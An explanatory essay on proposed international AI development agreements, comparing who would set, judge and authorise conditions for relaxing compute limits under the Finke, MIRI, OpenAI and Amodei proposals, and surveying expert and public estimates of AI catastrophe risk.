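# Who should set the terms for relaxing restrictions in an international AI development agreement

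## What has to be decided before restrictions can be relaxed?

An international AI development agreement would be a treaty under which states jointly hold back the development of advanced AI until it can proceed safely. The states that take on its obligations are its signatories, or "parties" in the term lawyers prefer. Researchers have published several proposals, but no such agreement is in force as of late November 2026. Under any such treaty, someone has to define "safely", judge whether that standard has been met, and lift the limits.

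The case for a limit starts from the risk of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment (making such a system reliably pursue what people want) before they build one, and that the result would plausibly be human extinction. It adds that a halt would help against misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so a state could sign without believing the extinction argument. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses a toy example to show how a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the example, the risk of extinction is 50% if the state builds superintelligence first, 60% if its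 rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A state that expects its rival to race therefore has reason to race, since 50% is better than 60%, but if it expects restraint it has reason to hold back, since racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. An agreement gives each side grounds to expect restraint from the other.

Under most proposals, the limit is meant to end eventually, because it also holds back whatever good advanced AI could do, though some authors would never allow certain levels of capability. Among the rest, the expected length varies widely. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a limit that lasts decades. Carlsmith reports a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that counts only the interests of people now alive, and finds that a few years is roughly the longest slowdown whose benefits outweigh its harms. Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future people would be a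 moral mistake, but he also suspects that states are less likely to adopt a regime with no serious plan for letting development resume.

Governments have so far agreed to much less than this. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's AI convention as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no ceiling on development. It needs five ratifications to take effect. By September 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

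Talks between the United States and China have mostly covered matters other than the terms for relaxing restrictions. In September their negotiators discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via The Straits Times). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". On 23 November, at the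 close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

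*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the heads of several AI companies have endorsed, without much detail, slowing down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. This already sets a condition for speeding up again, but it leaves open who would certify that the condition had been met.

### What relaxing means

One possible restriction is a compute limit, a ceiling on the number of calculations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train an AI model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is tight enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), one of the few works on how such an agreement might end, uses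 the same kind of limit because it makes relaxation easy to picture as raising the number when a certain condition holds.

Finke envisages raising the limit gradually, perhaps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ and some years later to 10²⁶, while inspections and chip tracking continue. Raising it beyond any training run that anyone could afford would effectively end the agreement, even if its text remained in force. Carlsmith also prefers steps to a single pause. Restraint would still apply at each new level, and there would be a realistic way to qualify for the next.

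A limit on training computation is only a proxy for danger, and it loosens over time even if nobody changes it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years would be equivalent to one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. This is one reason they would also restrict research on algorithms. Whoever maintains the limit may need to lower it, so the procedure for changing it should allow decreases as well as increases.

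A relaxation condition is a state of affairs that, once reached, allows a restriction to be loosened. A condition that ends the whole agreement is a termination condition, which Finke treats as a special case. The relaxation terms are the conditions and the rules for judging and acting on them.

A state can also end up training a larger model through amendment, withdrawal or violation. Amendment means rewriting the agreement's text, for any reason, and the new text normally binds only the states that accept it. If the treaty simply sets a limit of 10²⁴ with no way to change it, amendment is the only lawful way for everyone to go higher together. With relaxation terms, states try to agree in advance on a quicker way. In a withdrawal, one state leaves and the agreement continues to bind the others. In a violation, a state trains the larger model while the agreement still binds it. States can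 disagree over which of these has happened. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other signatories do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States is among those that consider North Korea in violation.

Drafters of an AI agreement can borrow a withdrawal clause from past treaties, but they will have to devise much of the terms for relaxing restrictions themselves. Finke reviewed nine treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit provisions deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

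### Writing, judging and authorising

Deciding when it is safe to relax restrictions involves three decisions: what conditions must be met, whether they have been met, and whether to authorise the change. Carlsmith separates the question of what the standards should be from the question of how to evaluate and approve compliance with them. Evaluation and approval can also be separate decisions.

One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. The signatories could write this condition into the treaty, and a panel of alignment researchers could judge whether it has been met, since diplomats are badly placed to tell a sound method from a plausible one. The United States and China, where most of the larger training runs would take place, could then have the authority to raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. These roles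 could also be divided differently. The panel could write the conditions as well, or the signatories could vote on whether the consensus exists. The treaty could also make the increase automatic once the panel reports. The panel's judgement would then be final, with no separate authorisation.

The wording of the condition affects which of these decisions carries the most power. Suppose the treaty requires an "established consensus" among researchers. If it doesn't say whether that means nine in ten of them or the absence of serious dissent, or whether AI company employees count, the panel that judges the condition will largely be writing it. If the treaty specifies a test and a pass mark, the panel only checks the result, and the people who chose the test hold the power. If the signatories may still refuse after a favourable report, for example because of unemployment or worsening relations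 between Washington and Beijing, the written condition is only one of several considerations.

The obstacles differ too. Carlsmith expects that it would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to set up international institutions that evaluate safety and approve further development without participating states also sharing algorithms and other sensitive intellectual property. This problem is greatest when judging whether a condition has been met, because a state might help write the condition and vote on the result but still refuse to let foreign experts examine its best model.

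These jobs can be assigned in a range of ways, from joint negotiation to decision by a created body. In joint negotiation, the signatories settle the relaxation terms among themselves, by consensus or by vote. A created body is an organisation set up by the agreement, with its own staff or experts, that the signatories have authorised to decide for them. Granting that authority is called delegation. A council of government representatives still counts as joint negotiation, even if it has permanent offices, because the states themselves cast the votes. Many of the interesting options fall between the two, such as Finke's proposal that a new organisation should draft the conditions and the signatories should then accept or reject them.

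### How many have to agree

Joint negotiation needs a decision rule that sets how many signatories, and which ones, must agree before the limit changes. A body created to make the decision needs such a rule for its own members too. Finke assumes for the sake of argument that the NATO members and China sign, and those 33 states can serve as an illustration.

Under consensus, the limit goes up if no state formally objects, so a state that dislikes the change can let it pass by staying silent. But any state, whether China or Iceland, can block the change by objecting.

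A simple majority requires more than half of the votes, here 17 if everyone votes. The NATO members could then raise the limit over China's opposition, and China seems unlikely to sign on those terms. A qualified majority sets a higher bar, such as two-thirds (22 votes) or three-quarters (25), but this does not protect China, because the other 32 members can clear any bar short of all 33. A rule would protect China if it required the agreement of China by name, or of every state in a named group that includes China. Which states must agree can therefore matter more than how many.

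Under tacit acceptance, a proposed new limit takes effect on a set date unless states object. This is faster than convening a conference and waiting for 33 governments to act. Some versions require several objections to block a change, while others let the change go ahead for every state except the objector. The opt-out version suits a compute limit poorly, because a state that objected to raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ on safety grounds would still be held to 10²⁴ while other states trained the models it was worried about.

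Every rule also needs a default for what happens to the restrictions if no decision is reached. The limit could stay at 10²⁴ until the signatories agree to raise it, or lapse on a fixed date unless they agree to keep it. Under consensus, a single objector could keep the limit in place with the first default, or make it lapse with the second.

### Why not settle the conditions at signing?

Nobody knows how to write the conditions for relaxing restrictions into the treaty at the start, although doing so would save a lot of trouble. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean progress in AI safety research together with society's ability to withstand AI's effects, such as stronger cyberattacks and economic upheaval, and says that how best to determine when preparedness is sufficient is an open problem. Scher and colleagues list some possible conditions, including an alignment field with a years-long record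 of solving its problems, but concede that "the exact details remain open to debate".

Part of the difficulty is a trade-off that Finke describes between accuracy and verifiability. An accurate condition captures whether the risks have really come down, and goes on doing so when companies with money at stake try to satisfy the letter of it, or when opponents of AI try to keep it from ever holding. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it holds, and the evidence is of a kind that all signatories trust. These are Finke's ratings of four candidates:

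| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and "medium" looks generous for the verifiability of preparedness, but the conditions that are easier to verify are generally less informative about whether relaxing restrictions would be safe. Everyone can verify that a date has passed, but that gives no information about whether alignment methods work, and developers confident that the limit will expire could spend the wait preparing to scale up. Incidents are easier to count than to interpret. A few quiet years with today's systems are weak evidence about systems that the agreement has kept anyone from building, and someone who wanted the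 limit to stay could cause an incident on purpose. At the other extreme, Finke considers asking an expert council to compare the likelihood of human extinction over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. No one could check the council's answer, though the question is very close to what the signatories want to know.

Practical tests seem to offer only a partial solution. In one exercise that Finke describes, testers with good incentives spent a cumulative 3,000 hours trying to draw harmful output from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The system would have passed if a treaty had set that as the standard. But in an openly accessible challenge that followed, several testers succeeded on all ten within five days.

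Finke would get around this by putting the restrictions in force at once and setting the relaxation conditions later. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer did roughly the reverse, committing states to research first and leaving binding limits to later protocols. Waiting to set the conditions has a benefit, since a few years under the limit would show how preparedness research fares when development slows. But Carlsmith warns that if a halt cannot hold worldwide for long, the questions about approving further development could become urgent quite quickly, and the standard worth insisting on may change if projects outside the agreement are catching up. Whoever writes the conditions may have to do so at short notice and more than once.

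## Who decides in the AI agreements proposed so far?

Finke gives the fullest answer. His agreement would last five years, during which the signatories would set up a new organisation. The organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing restrictions, the signatories would have to accept them, and the organisation would later determine whether they had been met. If the signatories can't agree on conditions by the end of the fifth year, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years, or terminate it.

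Finke requires the conditions the organisation accepts to cover preparedness for rogue AI (systems acting outside anyone's control), catastrophic misuse and catastrophic developments in society. Within those limits, the organisation has wide latitude. One possible condition he suggests is a capable AI model whose outputs researchers can explain completely in concepts people understand. Another is AI systems with mathematical proofs that they meet safety requirements, though he notes that many developers treat this as intractable. A third would require every signatory to submit a report on how it would handle advanced AI. He doesn't recommend any one of these over the others. The choice would affect who holds power later. The organisation would have wide discretion if it had to judge whether an explanation is complete. If the condition is a set of reports, any government could delay the relaxation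 by not submitting one.

It is less clear who authorises the increase itself. In Finke's basic model, the limit goes up once a condition is met. Combined with his timetable, this suggests that the signatories authorise later increases in advance, when they accept the conditions, and don't vote again after the organisation reports. They would settle the wording of the conditions, leaving the organisation to make the final decision on whether they have been met. Finke doesn't discuss what happens if China, say, thinks the organisation has got the facts wrong.

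The default also changes once the signatories accept some conditions. Until then, the agreement and its restrictions end after five years unless the signatories agree to an extension. Once they have accepted conditions, the limit presumably stays where it is until the organisation finds that one of them holds.

Acceptance seems to require the agreement of every signatory. In case that looks too unlikely, Finke suggests that the treaty could name a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough to move to the next phase. He wants the states to agree, and not just the organisation, because he expects them to differ in how seriously they take the risk. He guesses that when states judge relaxation conditions, they will care most about accuracy, then about preserving their sovereignty, then about verifiability, and least about precedent. The arrangement fits these priorities because an organisation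 with several years to study the problem should help with accuracy, and the right to reject its proposal protects sovereignty.

Finke says much less about the organisation itself, such as who would appoint its staff or how it would reach decisions. The signatories can turn down a proposal, but he doesn't say whether they can rewrite it. If they can't, and refusing means the agreement runs out, the organisation's first draft could be hard to refuse.

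### Two states with vetoes

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Their November 2025 paper includes a draft agreement that gives most of the power to two states. Article III creates an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body with its own staff under a Director-General. The council can expand later, and it may invite other signatories to join its debates without a vote. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that few states have to agree before the rules can change.

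The council needs consensus to make its own decisions, and without it nothing changes. Either member of the council can also veto a decision by the technical body.

Suppose the question is whether to raise the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article XIII, the technical body may test models that developers have trained within the existing limits, using methods it chooses, and the results help it judge whether the limits need revising. The Director-General can then propose a new limit under Article III, and Article IV allows the technical body to modify the limit through that process. The United States and China can each veto the change. No article lists conditions for raising the limit, so the technical body would rely on its own judgement.

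The other signatories would have trouble checking that judgement. Under Article XIII, the technical body may give them a summary of the test results, but it doesn't have to. Article X requires it to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China.

The articles and the commentary on them seem inconsistent about how hard it is to loosen the limit. Under the articles, the technical body may change the limit subject to a veto, so an increase would stand unless the United States or China vetoed it. But in the commentary on Article XIV, Scher and colleagues describe the agreement as resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, because doing so requires consensus on the council. An increase fails under either reading if China objects. The readings lead to different results if the council does nothing, for example because relations between the two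 governments have broken down and it has stopped meeting. The limit would then stay at 10²⁴ if loosening requires a council decision, but rise to 10²⁵ if the technical body's decision stands unless vetoed.

Article III also sets no deadline for a veto. A developer could start a large training run under the new limit, and a veto could restore the old limit halfway through.

Treating a large increase as more than a technical change could reconcile the two passages. Article XIV reserves "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles for formal amendment, which requires consensus on the council. Raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ might count as technical and raising it to 10²⁸ as fundamental, but the draft doesn't set a boundary between them. A simpler rule would let the technical body lower the limit unless a member vetoed the change, but raise it only after both members had approved.

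The Director-General can also change the compute limit immediately and alone if inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lasts only thirty days. Extending it requires the council's approval, which either member can refuse. Scher and colleagues probably had tightening in mind, for example after a discovery that lets developers do far more with 10²⁴ FLOP, though they don't restrict the power to tightening. On a literal reading, an emergency decrease is harder to keep in place than an ordinary increase, because the decrease lapses unless both members approve it, while the increase stands unless somebody vetoes it. The Director-General could get around this by proposing the same decrease again as an ordinary change, but a treaty designed for caution shouldn't make that necessary.

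### Larger training runs without a higher limit

A developer may not have to wait for the general limit to rise, because Article IV lets the technical body exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe. The draft's examples include medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exemption can cover a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, under the technical body's oversight, and either council member can veto it. An exemption is probably easier to obtain than a higher limit, since nobody has to show that large training runs are safe in general. The draft doesn't define what makes an activity safe enough, which leaves that judgement to the Director-General alone, whom the council appoints for four years and can recall.

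Raising the limit, however, might do less than it appears to. Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side may refuse or demand modifications. If the upper limit rose to 10²⁵ and this rule stayed, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would become legal but would still need approval from both countries' inspectors, whether the company was in France or California. China or the United States could therefore accept an increase and still block individual models that worried it.

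This might make the first increases easier to accept, because neither government would risk everything on one decision. It also means that a developer who has met every published standard could still wait for an inspector's signature for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Who decides that the danger is over?

Under Article XV, the agreement has unlimited duration, so the restrictions continue by default. A state may withdraw with notice, but it must give up its large clusters of AI chips before leaving. This requirement is meant to stop states from withdrawing to train bigger models.

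In the paper that accompanies the articles, Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research, with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

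They say world leaders may want to add other conditions, such as progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. But the conditions are suggestions, and the articles on the coalition's structure, on revision and on duration don't give anyone the job of certifying that the conditions have been met. The omission stands out because Article XII does provide for certification. It allows states to use sabotage or even military force as a last resort against a project that is trying to build superintelligence, and it requires such an action to end when the coalition certifies that the project has stopped.

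The technical body's powers don't fit the job, although it is the obvious candidate. Its tests under Article XIII cover models that developers have trained within the limits. Those tests can show that models of a permitted size are getting more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the limit. They are much weaker evidence that an alignment method would work on a superintelligence. Testing a model also can't establish whether researchers have reached a consensus.

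The fourth condition raises a further problem. Finke, who considers a global project as a possible condition for relaxing restrictions, points out that a state whose participation is required gains considerable influence over whether the agreement stays in force. If the project has to include both the United States and China, either could keep the restrictions in place by staying out, which would give each a second veto in addition to the one it holds on the council.

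In practice, the United States and China would decide. The council can amend the agreement by consensus, and amendments take effect without a vote of the other signatories, which departs from usual treaty practice. The other signatories may recommend amendments, which the council has to consider but doesn't have to adopt, and they may attend a review conference every three years. Unless the four conditions are written into the articles, the two governments could end the restrictions even if none of them were met.

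### The earlier fifteen-member version

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's proposal, appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same compute limits as the later version but spreads authority over them much more widely. All signatories belong to a conference that sets overall policy. A fifteen-member Executive Council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by the conference. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

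The technical staff propose changes to the compute limit here as well, but the council has to approve them. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. That means eight votes if every member votes, and six if only the quorum of ten does. The United States and China could therefore be outvoted even if they voted together, whether for or against raising the limit.

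Exempting a single activity, such as a medical AI system, from the limit requires two-thirds of the council, or ten votes, which is more than it would take to raise the limit for everyone. It's hard to see why anyone would want this, and it may be an oversight in a text that its writers call tentative.

The two versions also differ on what happens when the regulator doesn't respond. In the earlier one, a developer who reports a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead if the agency hasn't responded within thirty days, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. In the later one, the developer can't start without the two inspectors' written approval. MIRI seems to have made this change so that a training run can't be approved by accident because of bureaucratic delay.

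Changing the treaty itself is much harder than changing the limit. Under Article XIV of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at least a third of the signatories must support an amendment before the others formally consider it, and all signatories must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it can pass more quickly by tacit acceptance. It then takes effect unless a state rejects it within 90 days, so any one state can still block it.

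A majority of the council can therefore raise the limit, while any one signatory can block an amendment to abolish it. By raising the limit so high that it became meaningless, eight of the council's fifteen members could in effect end a treaty that 190 other states wanted to keep. The safeguard is again the rule that fundamental revisions require an amendment, but the earlier draft doesn't say who decides whether a revision is fundamental. Under that draft, the answer could determine whether the restrictions survive. It matters less in the later version, where the same two states control both kinds of revision.

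### Limits that only fall, and decisions on single models

Older proposals gave less thought to raising a limit. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. They expected the threshold only to fall, which makes sense because better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same amount of computation. But this expectation gave them little reason to work out who may raise the threshold.

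*International agreements on AI safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a separate decision for each model, so nobody would have to declare that AI in general had become safe enough. Developers working above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that evaluate AI systems, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would still need a standard for acceptable risk, and they would have to apply it repeatedly, under pressure from developers waiting for a decision.

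### The statements of 30 November 2026

Two leading AI companies have also begun to describe conditions for further AI development. Neither has proposed a treaty, but Finke urges companies to turn the conditions they already consider necessary for releasing a model into sufficient ones, which states could then use as conditions for relaxing restrictions.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

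This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, which is the cautious default. Altman and Brockman don't say who would receive the proof. They concede that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but don't say whose. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal rests on agreement among AI companies and gives governments no specific role. It doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

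OpenAI also controls a measure that would be used to restrain it and other companies. It wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Diario TI reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures, because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations as well, and publishing the figures at least gives competitors something to respond to. But a measure that only the developer can calculate is a poor basis for an agreement between companies, and a worse one for an agreement between the United States and China.

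Altman also distinguishes between two kinds of decision. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the immediate term, but says that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Researchers could reasonably judge whether people can still monitor a model, but how much smarter it should be is a political question that testing can't answer. If Altman is right, a technical body could decide on the early increases in capability but would eventually lack the authority to approve more. He doesn't say how society would then decide.

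In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, place independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI systems can develop their own successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and the government could block models it considered unsafe. Diario TI adds that public agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing and could block training or deployment.

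Amodei's proposal specifies most of what OpenAI leaves open. Lawmakers write the conditions, and agencies or licensed testers judge whether companies meet them and can refuse permission. The default depends on the provision. A company that hasn't met a safety threshold can't proceed until it does. But Amodei also suggests a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, and that restriction ends automatically, regardless of what anyone has learned during the wait.

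Amodei's proposal is national and would be hard to turn into an international agreement. If each country passed a similar law, each government would judge its own companies, so the United States would have to trust a Chinese agency's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and China would have to trust American findings. In an essay earlier in the autumn, Amodei called for the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, which leaves that judgement with Anthropic.

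Some American lawmakers want no relaxation terms at all. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Congress could still repeal such a law, so it would decide whether to lift the ban, a role that the other proposals give to a council or an agency.

The table sets out the main proposals. For the two MIRI drafts, it separates changes to the compute limit from changes to the treaty.

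| Proposal | Who writes the conditions | Who judges them | Who authorises the change | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | New organisation proposes, signatories accept | The new organisation | Signatories, apparently in advance, by accepting the conditions | Agreement ends after five years unless extended; once signatories accept conditions, the limit presumably stays until they hold |
| Scher and colleagues, changing the limit | No written conditions | Technical body | Technical body, unless the US or China vetoes (the commentary requires consensus) | Limit stays |
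| Scher and colleagues, ending the restrictions | Four suggestions, none in the articles | Nobody named | The US and China, by consensus | Restrictions continue indefinitely |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, changing the limit | No written conditions | Technical staff, then the council | Majority of a fifteen-member council | Limit stays |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, amending the treaty | No written conditions | Nobody named | All signatories; silence for 90 days is enough if the council recommends the change | Restrictions continue indefinitely |
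| OpenAI | AI companies, through shared standards | Nobody named | Nobody named | Developers stay below a threshold until they demonstrate safeguards |
| Amodei | National lawmakers | Public agencies or licensed third parties | The same bodies, through their power to block | Companies wait until they meet a safety threshold; the 60- to 90-day wait ends by itself |

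## How far apart are beliefs about AI risk?

The governments that would have to accept Finke's conditions for relaxing restrictions could disagree about how likely AI is to cause serious harm, which harms count, or how much risk the benefits justify. Suppose the United States and China both believe that raising the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. One might still want the increase because it expects faster medical research, while the other might refuse because it also expects mass unemployment. Better evidence could settle a disagreement about likelihood, but not one about how much risk to accept.

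### How likely is a catastrophe?

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 responses. The survey asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 25% or more, while 49% put it below 10%.

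Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers date from December 2024. Some researchers also object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

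Estimates depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people about to attend an event at Harvard, compared with 16.2% on a similar question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Some company insiders also give estimates well above the researchers' median. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Both spoke in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found participants through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

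Newer figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked this for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

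| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Medians don't show how far individual experts differ, but the gap between the rows is informative. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some of their disagreement about risk may therefore come from different expectations of how quickly AI will improve. A compute limit could reduce that part of the disagreement, since states that expect rapid progress without an agreement might expect much slower progress under one.

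Studies also define "catastrophe" very differently. The same panel estimated the chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they judged that 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. In that study, a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's table, it would mean more than 800 million deaths. Signatories would therefore have to agree on a definition before they could apply a treaty term that allowed relaxation once the risk of catastrophe fell below 1%.

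### Which harms count?

Many researchers who take extinction seriously worry more about other risks from AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were that concerned about dangerous groups acquiring powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A smaller share, 46%, were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, the risk that alignment research addresses most directly.

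An open-ended question produces an even larger difference. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* discusses a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name deepfakes first because deepfakes are already causing harm.

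States could differ from each other in the same way. Finke notes that a signatory might also weigh large-scale unemployment against rogue AI differently from a council of experts appointed by the signatories. Even if the council correctly reported that alignment methods work, a government facing high unemployment could still consider the increase unsafe.

Some harms matter to one government but not to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. France or Japan might want a condition for relaxing restrictions that addresses this risk, but presumably China, which the index behind the forecast already classifies as authoritarian, would not.

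Losing a military or economic advantage is another such harm. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. American officials may therefore see a long limit as a chance for China to catch up, while Chinese officials may see it as a way to keep China in second place. They could disagree about this even if they agreed entirely about the risk of extinction.

### How much risk do the benefits justify?

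AI Impacts also asked researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. About a third (34%) chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since 51% had put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 10% or more, at least a sixth of researchers seem to believe the risk is that high and still not want a slower pace. They may expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, or doubt that slowing down would reduce it.

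National security professionals seem less comfortable with risking a catastrophe for AI leadership. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global AI leadership. The respondents included former under secretaries in the US government and retired flag officers, people a president might consult about a treaty. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, supported the survey.

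Strong belief in the benefits doesn't always make a state want weaker conditions. Finke argues that a state expecting large gains from AI should care more about the accuracy of the conditions, because it has more to gain from relaxing the limit safely. Such a state would have reason to fund good tests, and more reason to resent a condition that kept the limit in place after the danger had passed.

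### What does the public believe?

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

The public is less hopeful about AI than the experts, but it is not more worried about every risk. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 35% chance to the smaller disaster of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while experts gave it 62%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 42% of the public members expect AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, against 57.5% of experts. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey with a much wider gap, 17% of American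 adults against 56% of experts.

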